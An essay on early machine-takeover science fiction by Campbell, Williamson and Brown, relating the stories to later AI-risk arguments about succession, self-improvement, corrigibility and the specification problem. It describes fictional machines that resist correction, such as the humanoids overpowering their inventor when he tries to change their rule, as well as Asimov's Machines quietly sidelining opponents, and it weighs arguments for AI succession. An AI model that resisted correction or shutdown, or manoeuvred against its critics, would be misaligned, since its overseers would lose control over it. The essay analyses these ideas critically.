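# Machine-takeover science fiction from the 1930s to the 1950s: Campbell, Williamson and Brown

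## The pulp magazines and what a story can show about machines

In machine-takeover science fiction, machines gain lasting control over human affairs, whether or not they are hostile. American writers produced a good deal of it between the early 1930s and the mid-1950s, mostly for the pulps, cheap fiction magazines printed on wood-pulp paper. Three of the stories resemble arguments that researchers later made about artificial intelligence. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design better machines and outlive mankind. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots care for people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to decide. Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) is about a computer that nobody can switch off.

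### The magazines and the three writers

Hugo Gernsback started Amazing Stories in 1926, which gave science fiction its own magazine on American newsstands. He advertised the new genre as prophecy and used Jules Verne's picture to promote it. Jack Williamson, who wrote for Gernsback, described working for him in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991). Gernsback paid half a cent a word or less, at most $25 for a 5,000-word story, and Williamson eventually needed an attorney to collect. A later Gernsback magazine had a staff of experts who were supposed to check the science, but as far as Williamson knew, they never looked at his work.

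Campbell (1910–1971) sold his first stories as a teenager and took a physics degree in 1932, the year "The Last Evolution" came out in Amazing. By then Gernsback had lost the magazine and T. O'Conor Sloane was editing it. In September 1937 the publisher Street & Smith made Campbell editor of the rival magazine Astounding. He kept the post until he died, and according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Campbell, John W, Jr*, he wrote almost no fiction after taking it. Other writers used his ideas in their stories. He sent his authors long letters of criticism, and Isaac Asimov always gave him a share of the credit for the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules meant to keep Asimov's robots from harming people. Astounding dominated the field through the war years until about 1950.

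Williamson (1908–2006) grew up on an isolated homestead in New Mexico and had six years of schooling when he sold his first story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Williamson, Jack* dates that story to the December 1928 Amazing and "With Folded Hands" to the July 1947 Astounding. Brown (1906–1972) was a journalist and a prize-winning detective novelist who also wrote science fiction. His speciality was the vignette, a very short piece that ends with a sudden and often cruel joke. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Brown, Fredric* counts 38 vignettes among the 47 pieces in one of his collections. "Answer" is also a vignette, though not strictly a pulp story, since it first appeared in a hardcover collection, *Angels and Spaceships*.

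Campbell wrote the hopeful story of 1932 and, as an editor, published Williamson's warning, "With Folded Hands", fifteen years later. There is little evidence that he changed his mind about machines in between. Williamson wrote the story without consulting Campbell, who liked it and bought it. Williamson also remembered him as an editor firmly committed to a positive view of technology. And Campbell had already published a gloomier machine story of his own, under a pseudonym, in 1935.

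Williamson described a change in the public mood. In the 1920s and 1930s, he told McCaffery, people thought technology was wonderful, and Einstein, Edison and Henry Ford were heroes. He wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the war, when "the shadow of the atomic bomb had just fallen over SF". He said the story grew out of a general feeling that things made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. He never turned against technology himself, and by the 1980s he thought the loss of confidence in it had gone too far. He called any utopia without technology wrongheaded.

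This is one man's recollection forty years later, and it is a little too neat. Williamson himself noticed that Gernsback preached progress while reprinting H. G. Wells's stories against it. The idea behind Williamson's warning was already more than eighty years old, so it didn't come from Hiroshima, though Hiroshima may well explain why he wrote the warning when he did and why readers were ready for it.

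### Earlier machine takeovers

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, wrote in a Christchurch newspaper that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and a single Machine supplies all their bodily needs, until its repair system breaks down and their world collapses. In Karel Čapek's play "R.U.R." (1920), which gave English the word "robot", factory-made workers acquire feelings, come to despise their masters and exterminate them.

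The pulps took up the theme early. In March 1919, All-Story Weekly printed Michael Williams's "The Mind Machine", about a rogue artificial intelligence behind a worldwide wave of "accidents". Ten years later Weird Tales ran "Automata", by S. Fowler Wright, a British writer who hated birth control and the motor car. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wright, S Fowler* describes it as three parables about machines taking over human prerogatives, and Joshua Glenn (2010) summarises all three in *Radium-Age Robots*. In the first, a distinguished scientist tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take mankind's place. In the second, machines are everywhere and hardly any children are born. In the third, one of the few remaining humans is to die because he fails to properly finish a picture, a job that machines can't do because it takes imagination.

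Wright's machines also design their own offspring, the step that matters most for Campbell. In Wright's account, only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented the outcome. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early fiction about self-reproducing machines, compares this with Butler, who had come to much the same view.

In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), alien robots are amused to hear that humans think themselves the masters of their machines. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots visit Earth and discover that humans designed their ancestors. In Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the last three battle robots die out. Black Gate's *A Whole World of Metal Men?* explains that this happens because their makers built them able to kill but not to create.

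### Three ways to lose control

The stories by Campbell, Williamson and Brown each turn on a different loss.

In a succession story, machines replace mankind and someone regards them as its heirs. One of the last two men in Campbell's "The Last Evolution" calls the machines "the children of men". Humanity dies out in these stories, but with the consolation that something of it carries on.

Under control through care, people survive and may be healthier and safer than ever, but machines make the decisions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Automation* notes that writers saw a darker side to this early on, because people can regard work as what justifies their existence, and a machine that does all the work takes that justification away. The loss may not be obvious, since freedom from labour is an old utopian hope.

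Losing the means to switch a machine off is a narrower matter, because everything else may be unchanged. People may still have their jobs, their governments and their opinions, but they can no longer stop the machine if they come to regret it.

Any one of these can happen without the others. If a plague killed everyone and left obedient machines behind, the machines would succeed humanity even though people had never lost the ability to turn them off. People cared for by machines might have a working off switch and never want to use it. And a machine that had made itself impossible to turn off might still do exactly what people asked.

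None of the three needs a machine that hates people. Čapek's robots do hate their masters, and the plot of "R.U.R." depends on it, but the machines in the other works would pass a check for ill will. Butler thought man would probably be "better off in his state of domestication under the beneficent rule of the machines". Wright's draughtsman faces death over unsatisfactory work. In Campbell's story, invaders from another solar system kill mankind, and the machines are on mankind's side. Williamson's robots exist to serve. A machine has a reason to protect the switch as soon as it has a job that it can't do while it is off.

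### Anticipation and influence

A story anticipates a later argument if it contains the argument's main steps. It influences the argument only if the later author drew on it, and claiming this requires evidence, such as a letter, an acknowledgement or a quotation.

The weaker claim needs only dates and a careful comparison. Taylor and Dorin (2018) make such a claim in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* when they write that Butler, Wright, Campbell and Philip K. Dick "strongly foreshadow" present-day interest in the technological singularity, the idea that machines which improve machines could set off runaway progress. They don't say that anyone now writing about the singularity got the idea from Wright. They can say more about Forster, because he acknowledged Butler's influence in print.

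Resemblance alone is a bad guide to influence, because writers who look at the same factories can reach the same idea separately. When McCaffery suggested that the living sun in one of Williamson's later novels might have come straight from Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, Williamson answered that he admired Stapledon but couldn't document any specific influence. He had planned a story about a sentient mountain long before he knew Stapledon's work. Butler believed that George Eliot had "cribbed" from him when she wrote about self-reproducing machines in 1879. Taylor and Dorin think the truth was more complicated, and Eliot's narrator remarks that such ideas "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs".

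### What a story can prove

If a story contains the steps of a serious argument, that shows someone could imagine the chain of events and tell it without an obvious contradiction, but not that the chain is likely.

In his first published piece, an editorial, Williamson argued that science fiction tested new ideas before scientists got to them. By the time he spoke to McCaffery, he thought he had perhaps exaggerated. He said the average author in the field is more a stage magician than a prophet, and that once the plot is moving, a writer may end up "opting for the least probable event rather than the most probable" because he wants the unexpected. This is a reason to be wary of treating the pulps as forecasts, especially Brown's stories, because his chosen form depends on a surprise in the last line.

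The fullest statement of the objection is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an October 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He had used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he brought up AI, people answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Though they didn't believe the films, they treated them as something like historical precedents, as if the events had happened on another planet.

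He gives several reasons why this goes wrong. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while an author has to pick one and fill it with detail. The author can't say "I don't know", even if the characters are ignorant. Each added detail also has to come true. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the steps before it, the whole plot has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Readers tend not to notice how unlikely the plot is, because they take in the finished story as a whole.

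Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of candidates. He calls a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* a hundred-bit proposition, meaning that it is one of 2 to the power of 100 possibilities. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would narrow these to four, and only then would it make sense to ask about this scenario in particular. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like the film has not done this narrowing.

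Writers also tend to choose futures that make entertaining stories. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That may be far more probable than a heroic victory over robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Pulp writers, paid half a cent a word, surely felt the same pressure to entertain. Even "The Last Evolution", which kills off the human race, leaves the reader with somebody to care about.

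The objection seems right about forecasting, but a story can also test a plan for making machines safe. Such plans usually rest on a general claim that people will be all right if the machine follows a certain rule or has a certain switch. A single possible case in which the condition holds and people are harmed anyway refutes that claim, however improbable the case is. The case has to respect the terms of the plan, so a story in which the machine breaks its rule doesn't count against the rule. But if the machine keeps the rule and people are still harmed, the plan has a gap, and its author has to close it or explain why it won't matter in practice. The story can't show how much the gap matters, because that depends on how likely the case is.

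Williamson's way of working suits this use. He told McCaffery that he always began with an abstract idea, worked out its implications, and only then looked for characters and a plot. A reader can separate the idea from the characters and examine it on its own. Yudkowsky would presumably insist on doing so, since he holds that an issue has "to be argued in its own right", whatever an author chose to depict.

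The defence doesn't help the three stories equally. Williamson's can count against a rule, and Brown's against reliance on a switch. Campbell's is harder to defend this way because its central point is a prediction rather than a criticism of a safety plan. It predicts that a machine able to design a better machine will start a process that quickly outpaces its makers, and one imagined case can't establish a prediction.

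## Machines that design better machines and outlive mankind

In Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), mankind has nearly died out on its own before anyone designs a superior machine. The story opens in 2538, when machines contentedly do all the productive work and most people fill their time with games and mock battles. The population fell from close to ten billion in 2100 to two million by 2500, halving about every 33 years. At that rate, about 400 people would be left after another four centuries. Campbell never explains the decline, but he mentions that nobody needs to work and lets the reader connect the two.

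Invaders from another star, not the machines, do the killing. These Outsiders arrive with a hundred ships and a green beam that destroys every living thing, down to the microbes, but leaves machines unharmed. The machines wreck this fleet and then learn that nearly ten thousand more ships are a few days away. They need the Outsiders' power source, which annihilates matter, and a defence against the beam.

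### The chain of designs

Nearly all the machines join in building one new brain, F-1, which they load with everything the science machines know and finish in a day. F-1 asks a human scientist named Roal for his thoughts. Roal has been wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton. F-1 can't reach his guess at the answer by logic, but finds it perfect when it works backwards from it. F-1 uses the guess to build F-2, a smaller machine powered by the annihilation of matter.

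The effort burns out F-1's generators. F-2 reports that they could be repaired but adds, "It is not worth it, my type is better," and takes F-1 apart with a beam. It then builds C-R-U-1, a machine for ruling rather than for science, which directs the building of thousands of small warships. They fail to stop the main fleet. F-2 has wrongly concluded that nothing can block the green beam. It eventually discovers a screen that can, but is able to shelter only Roal and his colleague Trest, and everyone else on Earth dies.

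F-2's last project also starts from a remark of Roal's, who imagines a machine made "of pure, living force" instead of metal. F-2 leaves to build one. Both big advances therefore begin with a human hunch, and the machines supply the knowledge and the engineering. It isn't clear that the process could continue without people, and apparently it doesn't. F-2, who turns out to be the narrator, is writing some 125,000 years later, when there are countless millions of force-beings, but mentions no better design.

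### The force-being that attacked its maker

F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to make a globe of white light about a foot across. F-2 tries to read the globe's mind but can't. The globe tells F-2, "You, of matter, are inefficient", adds that it can exist alone, and fires. F-2 dodges and turns the power plant on the globe until it shrinks to nothing. Then F-2 runs the process again. This time a golden globe appears, tells F-2 that it once came near to destroying all things, and fills everyone present with well-being. The golden globe then frightens the Outsiders back to their own planet without killing any.

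In Campbell's story, F-2 makes two force-beings, apparently by the same method, and one of them, the white globe, tries to kill it. Summaries tend to leave this out. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) and Project Gutenberg's automatic summary both omit the white globe. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* mentions the further rounds of design but not that one of them went wrong. Without the white globe, this is a story about machines that keep getting more powerful and stay good.

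Campbell gives no reason for the difference. The only change he records between the two attempts is that C-R-U-1 now floats beside F-2, and he doesn't describe C-R-U-1 doing anything. F-2 was loyal to mankind and had promised to drive the Outsiders out. The golden globe carries out that promise, but the white one shows no interest in it. In this story, then, a machine doesn't automatically inherit its designer's aims, even when the designer is brilliant and means well.

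In a less comfortable reading, the white globe did inherit F-2's rule that a better type needn't keep a worse one. F-2 had scrapped F-1 within moments of its own creation because it judged its own type better, and the white globe passes the same judgement on F-2. Campbell may not have intended this, but the word "inefficient" comes back on the last page, where F-2 applies it to mankind and to its own kind before going to its death.

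F-2 wins the fight because it controls the stronger power source and because the white globe attacks while it is still small. The golden globe doubles in size within moments. If the white globe had waited to grow, F-2 would probably have lost, and waiting wouldn't have given the white globe away, because F-2 couldn't read its mind. F-2 seems to trust the golden globe because of what the globe tells it and a pleasant feeling.

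*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) calls for research into ways of fixing an AI's values so firmly that they would survive an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvements. This might be hard because the risk of losing the original aim accumulates with each redesign. If each redesign independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the aim, the chance that it has survived falls below one half by the fourteenth. The real odds could be better, because a machine that cares about its aim has a reason to check its successor's, and a more capable machine may be better at checking. F-2 had the same reason but no way to inspect a mind more advanced than its own.

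### Roal's case for succession

Roal argues twice that the machines are mankind's proper heirs, first as the beams approach and again when only he and Trest are left. Machines, he says, can advance overnight where man needs thousands of years, and they are free of infirmities such as sickness and decay. In his view, man has always been a parasite, first on plants and then on machines. Chance could never have assembled a machine able to copy itself, he reasons, so nature needed life to build one. Now life has "done its duty", and nature has removed the parasite that would have held the machines back. Roal concludes that man is gone "and it is better".

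The story supports the premise about speed but not the one about infirmity. Roal complains that a slight injury can make a man useless for ever, yet F-1 went for scrap after a single injury, and F-2 ends its days worn and oxidised. His talk of duty also mistakes a cause for a purpose. Life had to exist before machines could, but fish had to exist before people could, and we don't conclude that fish had a duty to produce people. The Outsiders, not Nature, removed mankind, because they wanted the planets.

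Even if we grant all of Roal's premises, Roal still has to show that being more adaptable makes something better. Adaptability helps a creature get what it wants, and whether that is good depends on what it wants. Bacteria adapt much faster than people do, but that doesn't make them better than people. The white globe presumably improved on F-2 in every respect that Roal admires, yet Campbell plainly doesn't want the reader to cheer for it.

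Roal could make a better argument, that the machines will carry on what mattered in people. F-2 promises this when it talks of "completing the dreams you dreamt". If that is true, something of value does survive. But this argument depends on F-2's character, not its speed, and it would have failed if the white globe had won.

### Succession's defenders and critics today

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made a more careful case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that nobody governs humanity as a whole and that there is no consensus on how to run the world. He expected researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to go beyond the human level, and he expected the most intelligent things around to gain resources and power over time. Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to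 people augmented by it, is inevitable, but said it could turn out well or badly.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the last looks the weakest. Roal tells the machines in 2538 that they are already far more intelligent than people, yet they serve people and die defending them. A being can be clever enough to take power without wanting it. Sutton's best reply would be to stress the words "over time", since one machine that wants power may be enough, and the white globe wanted it as soon as it existed.

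Separately, Sutton encouraged people to feel positive about succession. He described it as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, in which beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work give way to beings designed by intelligence. He thinks people can largely choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Roal chose to see the machines as offspring when he called them "the children of men".

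Patel doubted that kinship is much reason to accept a successor. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them. He wanted people to give AI something like the honesty and integrity that parents try to give children, rather than a fixed plan for its life. Sutton asked whether everybody shares any values, and warned against the feeling that humans are entitled to the future because they were here first. But he agreed that change should be voluntary. Roal's succession was not voluntary, because nobody asked the other two million people.

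Some people go further than Sutton. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held the symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Many attendees thought that AIs could become humanity's moral superiors. The idea of a worthy successor fills the gap in Roal's argument by requiring an heir to qualify by its worth. But somebody then has to recognise worth in a mind beyond their own, as F-2 had to.

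Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that value is always value to someone, so it makes little sense to call a future better from no one's point of view. A successionist can answer that the AIs would be someone. That may be right if they are conscious, but then the whole case for succession depends on whether they are, which nobody has settled. Campbell could skip that question because his narrator is a machine with memories and friends.

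A LessWrong post, *Alignment and succession*, objects to measuring value by a quantity such as complexity or intelligence. One reader agreed that anyone whose formula gives the top score to a cloud of gas should distrust the formula, but added that a milder successionist, who wants AI to replace humanity, needn't maximise anything. Such a person might want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. The objection doesn't apply to this view, but its holder still has to explain why humans must be replaced.

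*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats succession as humanity ceasing to set its own goals, which could happen while everyone stays alive and comfortable. On that view, Campbell's people had partly done this before the Outsiders came, though humans still ruled alongside machines.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why the idea attracts people. He suggests that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and that people feel relief when someone describes their replacement as desirable, heroic or at least inevitable. Roal fits this account well, since within hours of losing his species he explains why it is all for the best. One reader objected that such an explanation would discredit nearly any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous. Kulveit answered that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he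 discusses, and that competent ones who look at the reasons see clear mistakes. The reader seems right about the logic, because a comforting belief can still be true. Roal's argument fails because it has gaps, which would be there even if it gave him no comfort.

### A machine that leaves and weapons that don't stop

Campbell imagined another result of self-improvement in "The Machine" (1935), which he published as Don A. Stuart. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to making better versions of itself. The resulting machine meets all their needs. Over many generations they forget how to look after themselves and begin to worship the machine, which decides that it is harming them and leaves.

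Here the original aim, to improve people's lives, seems to survive every redesign, but the Machine's view of how to achieve it changes, and no one else has a say. After leaving its makers, the Machine comes to Earth and runs everything there for about 150 years, then leaves when people are again growing ignorant and helpless. The food dispensers stop and most people turn savage, though a few hobbyists who had grown crops and built an old-fashioned aeroplane manage to start again. Some generations later their descendants drift south, where food grows wild, and begin to worship the Machine's memory.

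The Machine had spent ages improving itself, yet it made the same mistake on two planets, and its cure didn't last on the second. It could recognize that its care was doing harm and act on that, which Williamson's humanoids never do. A great many people died as a result. The Machine accepted their deaths because it put the good of the race above that of individuals, though the people who depended on it for food might have disagreed.

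The machines in Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) also keep their original aim, and this causes the trouble. The United States and its allies are losing a long war with the Soviet Union when they bring in the claws, small robots that hunt by body heat and cut people to pieces. Automatic underground factories build the claws, and human engineers stay away because of the danger. American soldiers wear a radiation band that disables any claw that comes close. Then the factories start designing new types by themselves. One looks like a wounded soldier and another like a small boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers let them into their bunkers out of pity. The new types have lead linings, so the bands no longer work.

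As one character remarks, the robots are "carrying out the original idea". They were built to find and kill living people, and they still do. The only change is that they no longer spare their own side. The engineers had protected their side with a wristband that jammed the robots, without making that protection part of the robots' purpose. A factory trying to build a better killer would naturally treat the wristband as an obstacle.

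Major Hendricks, the American officer at the centre of the story, wonders whether he is watching "the race to come after man". A Polish soldier tells him that the claws are only machines with a job. By Roal's standards Hendricks has a point, because the claws adapt overnight and never fall ill, though few people would call them worthy heirs. By the last scene, Hendricks has given a young woman a spaceship and directions to his government's secret base on the Moon, and she has turned out to be another model of robot. As her duplicates close in on him, he realises that they carry a bomb designed to destroy the other varieties. Their makers did not give them this purpose, which seems to have come from competition between separate lines of design. Campbell's story leaves out this possibility because his machines all work together.

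Dick described the story's theme as the question of who is human and who only appears to be, in an account quoted by the reference site Philip K. Dick Fans. The self-designing factories are there to produce convincing impostors, so he probably didn't intend them as a theory of self-improvement.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out a theory of machines that design better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far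 behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition guarantees a better designer, but an explosion also depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never reaches two years, however many redesigns there are. If every redesign takes a year, progress is steady. If each takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, progress keeps slowing. Good's premises don't settle which of these would happen. Campbell's timings don't point clearly to an explosion either. F-1 takes a day and F-2 apparently a few minutes, but the power plant for the force-beings takes many hours.

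OpenAI said in February 2026 that a version of its model GPT-5.3-Codex had debugged its own training and contributed to its own design, the futurist John Smart recounts in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*. By the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research.

Campbell described most of Good's process 33 years before Good did. In Campbell's story, a machine designs a better one at a speed people can't match, and the new machine isn't docile. But Campbell had only part of Good's argument for expecting this. His machines can't make the crucial leaps without Roal, whereas Good's machine by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including having hunches.

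Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The remark shows that he knew such stories, but not that he had read Campbell's. Outside science fiction, Butler and Eliot had written about machines that evolve, but said less about machines deliberately designing better ones. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal described space colonies that could build new and better colonies. As *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts, however, people would live in these colonies, and Bernal expected people to keep artificial life from evolving freely except in experiments.

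Mathematicians came closer. In a lecture around 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. John von Neumann, lecturing in 1949, argued that above a certain level of complexity a machine could produce others "of higher potentialities than itself", a phrase that Muehlhauser (2012) lists in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Von Neumann's lectures weren't published until 1966, so Good's "seldom" seems a fair description of what a reader could find in 1965.

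One of the exceptions was Good's own *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), in which he had already written that a good enough machine could design an even better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". F-2, which had that aim, built a white globe that lacked it.

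## Robots whose care leaves people nothing to decide

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have the aim that Good recommended, to serve human beings. Unlike F-2's white globe, they never lose that aim, but they cause trouble by carrying it out so completely.

### The takeover of Two Rivers

Underhill sells androids, a clumsy kind of household robot, in the town of Two Rivers, and he is behind on his loans. One afternoon he finds a new building on a lot that had been vacant, with a small black robot called a humanoid in the window. Its nameplate carries the Prime Directive, the rule that governs all humanoids: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm." One central brain on Wing IV, a planet 109 light-years away, controls every humanoid. Sam Moskowitz later reprinted the story in his anthology *Doorway Into Time*.

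The humanoids offer every home a free trial, but people must sign over all their property to get the full service. Underhill refuses to sign, but his refusal makes little difference. One of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer who has seen a humanoid wants a refund for her android. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, stops lending to Underhill. Humanoids soon work at its windows and file for his bankruptcy. The judges and attorneys also have humanoid assistants, so the case takes only a few days. A humanoid then drives a bulldozer into his shop.

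When Underhill runs a stop light in a fury, a humanoid officer catches up with him. It lets him off but explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. At home, his wife, Aurora, has accepted the free trial. The humanoids rebuild the house with doors, windows and taps that only they can work. They take away the kitchen knives, Aurora's needles and their son's football. When Underhill sourly suggests wooden blocks for the new game room, a humanoid objects to the splinters and offers plastic ones.

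Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. They may not enter his rooms or interfere with him, even to help, unless he asks. He and Underhill build a device meant to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV and destroy the central brain. They fire it, but the humanoids across the alley go on working. The humanoids had known about the project and shielded the brain. They let Sledge finish because his device would give them unlimited power once the metals that fuelled their old plants ran out.

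Sledge collapses, but the nearest humanoid does nothing, because the danger to the Prime Directive is over and Sledge's immunity applies again. Gasping on the floor, he gives up his immunity. The next day he is sitting in a hospital bed, pink and cheerful, with a bandage round the back of his head. A humanoid says that a brain tumour had made him imagine he invented them. On the drive home, another asks Underhill whether he is unhappy. He answers that he is perfectly happy and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

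### A machine its maker couldn't correct

As a young physicist on Wing IV, Sledge had published a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside the atom. Neither he nor the military authorities who cleared the paper saw that it could be used to make a weapon. Other people did, and the war that followed killed nearly everything on the planet. Politicians and soldiers then wanted to use his robots to loot other worlds, so he built a central brain that would follow one rule for ever and protect that rule from anyone who tried to change it.

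Some time later a man got past the defences and tried to shoot Sledge. Sledge had assumed that most people were grateful, so he toured the planet to find out why the man hated him. He found people with nothing left to do. He went back to rewrite the Directive, but the humanoids overpowered him. They told him that wanting to alter the Directive had made him as dangerous as any man. His immunity didn't help because he had ranked it below the Directive.

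If a machine's makers can correct it, a thief or a dictator may be able to redirect it in the same way, but if nobody can redirect it, it keeps whatever mistakes its makers put in. AI researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and Sledge deliberately gave that up to prevent misuse. The brain judged every proposed change by the Directive, and the Directive is never wrong by its own standard, so the brain couldn't make an exception for a well-meant repair.

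Such a lock is worth having if the chance of misuse times the harm it would do is greater than the chance that the rule is wrong times the harm of being stuck with it. Sledge had just seen misuse ruin a planet. He put the chance of a wrong rule at about zero and thought his creation "forever free from any possible choice of evil". But a wrong rule that nobody can change does harm indefinitely on every world the machines reach. Even if misuse were ten times as likely as a wrong rule, the lock would not be worth having if the wrong rule did more than ten times the damage.

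Sledge could have taken a middle course by locking the rule but leaving a way to shut down the brain, perhaps one that several people had to operate together. A thief usually wants to give a machine new orders and has much less use for the power to stop it. A saboteur might have abused the switch, and people who had come to depend on the humanoids might have starved, as people do when Campbell's Machine leaves. Sledge would also have had to stop the humanoids from disabling the switch.

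Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a related warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites. If people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, he argued, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they actually want. Sledge was certain, but he had lived for years beside the brain on an island where the humanoids allowed no other people, so nobody could tell him what their service was like. Since a builder can be certain and still be wrong, keeping the ability to interfere seems safer than relying on certainty.

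### The words that do the damage

In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) finds the same basic assumptions in the Prime Directive and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. The Directive has no counterpart to the Third Law, but Stoddard points out that the humanoids preserve themselves anyway, because otherwise they couldn't serve or guard anyone.

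When Street & Smith (1947) published the story in Astounding, the line under the title read, "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" This puts the blame on the words "guard men from harm", which is mostly right. Those words set no lower limit on what counts as harm. A splinter counts, and so does a sweet, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. They also leave open who judges, and what a robot should do when a person wants something unsafe. Obedience comes first in the Directive's wording, but in practice the humanoids put guarding people above obeying them.

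Asimov's laws have the same weakness. The First Law's clause about inaction has the same effect as "guard", and the Second Law explicitly ranks orders below it. If one of Asimov's robots thought a football dangerous enough to count as harm, it would have to take the ball away, whatever the child said. It could leave the ball alone only if it took "harm" to mean roughly what a sensible person means, and the wording doesn't require that. A designer can't simply remove the clause, because the First Law would then let a robot watch someone drown.

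Researchers call this the specification problem: it is hard to state a goal so that a machine that pursues it fully does what its makers wanted. Suppose a humanoid scores activities only by their risk. Cooking carries a small chance of a burn and not cooking carries none, so it bans cooking, however much Aurora enjoys it. Adding happiness to the score isn't enough to fix this, because surgery can make Aurora happy without giving her back the stove. The humanoids already say that they exist to increase happiness as well as safety. Many human rules work only because nobody follows them completely. Sledge, who gave the humanoids their goal, complains that he "had never meant it to be applied so thoroughly".

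Richard Loosemore objects to scenarios of this kind in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. If a person suggested making everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, he writes, most people would take it as a sign of insanity, so it is strange to call a machine that suggests the same thing superintelligent. The humanoids are a partial answer to this objection. They understand people well enough to know that the truth about Sledge's operation would upset Underhill, so they invent a tumour, but they have no reason to prefer Sledge's intention to his wording. Loosemore's objection is stronger against the builder, since an engineer who can make a machine understand people that well might also be able to make it do what they mean.

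In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov took a favourable view of machines that steer mankind. As Stoddard summarises it, computers called Machines, bound by the Three Laws, guide the economy of a world divided into four regions. They start making small errors, and the World Coordinator investigates. The executives who lose money and influence from each error turn out to belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes planning by the Machines. The Machines aim at what is best for humanity, which includes their own survival, so they quietly push their opponents aside.

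The humanoids reason much the same way about Sledge. Asimov's Machines do far less harm, but the reader can relax mainly because Asimov guarantees that they are right about what is good for people. Nobody in the story has that guarantee, and the people with the most reason to look for a mistake are losing influence. Everyone in Two Rivers, by contrast, can at least see what the humanoids are doing.

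### What safe and happy people lose

Aurora's case supports the view that people lose the power to choose, and to change their minds afterwards. At first she is delighted, because the humanoid cooks, does her hair and gives her daughter Gay a music lesson. It would still leave if she asked, but she has no wish to ask. Later it takes her stove, her car, her sweets and her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. She cries and asks if they can ever get rid of it, and a humanoid replies that it serves all men for ever. She lost the ability to end the service at some point while she was still enjoying it, so her satisfaction did not reveal the loss.

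Eleven-year-old Gay gives up the violin, although nobody forbids it, because she sees no point in practising when she can never match a humanoid. This part of the warning is less convincing. Sledge includes chess among the things people no longer find worth doing, but people still play it decades after a computer beat the world champion. People may mind being second best less when most other choices are still open to them.

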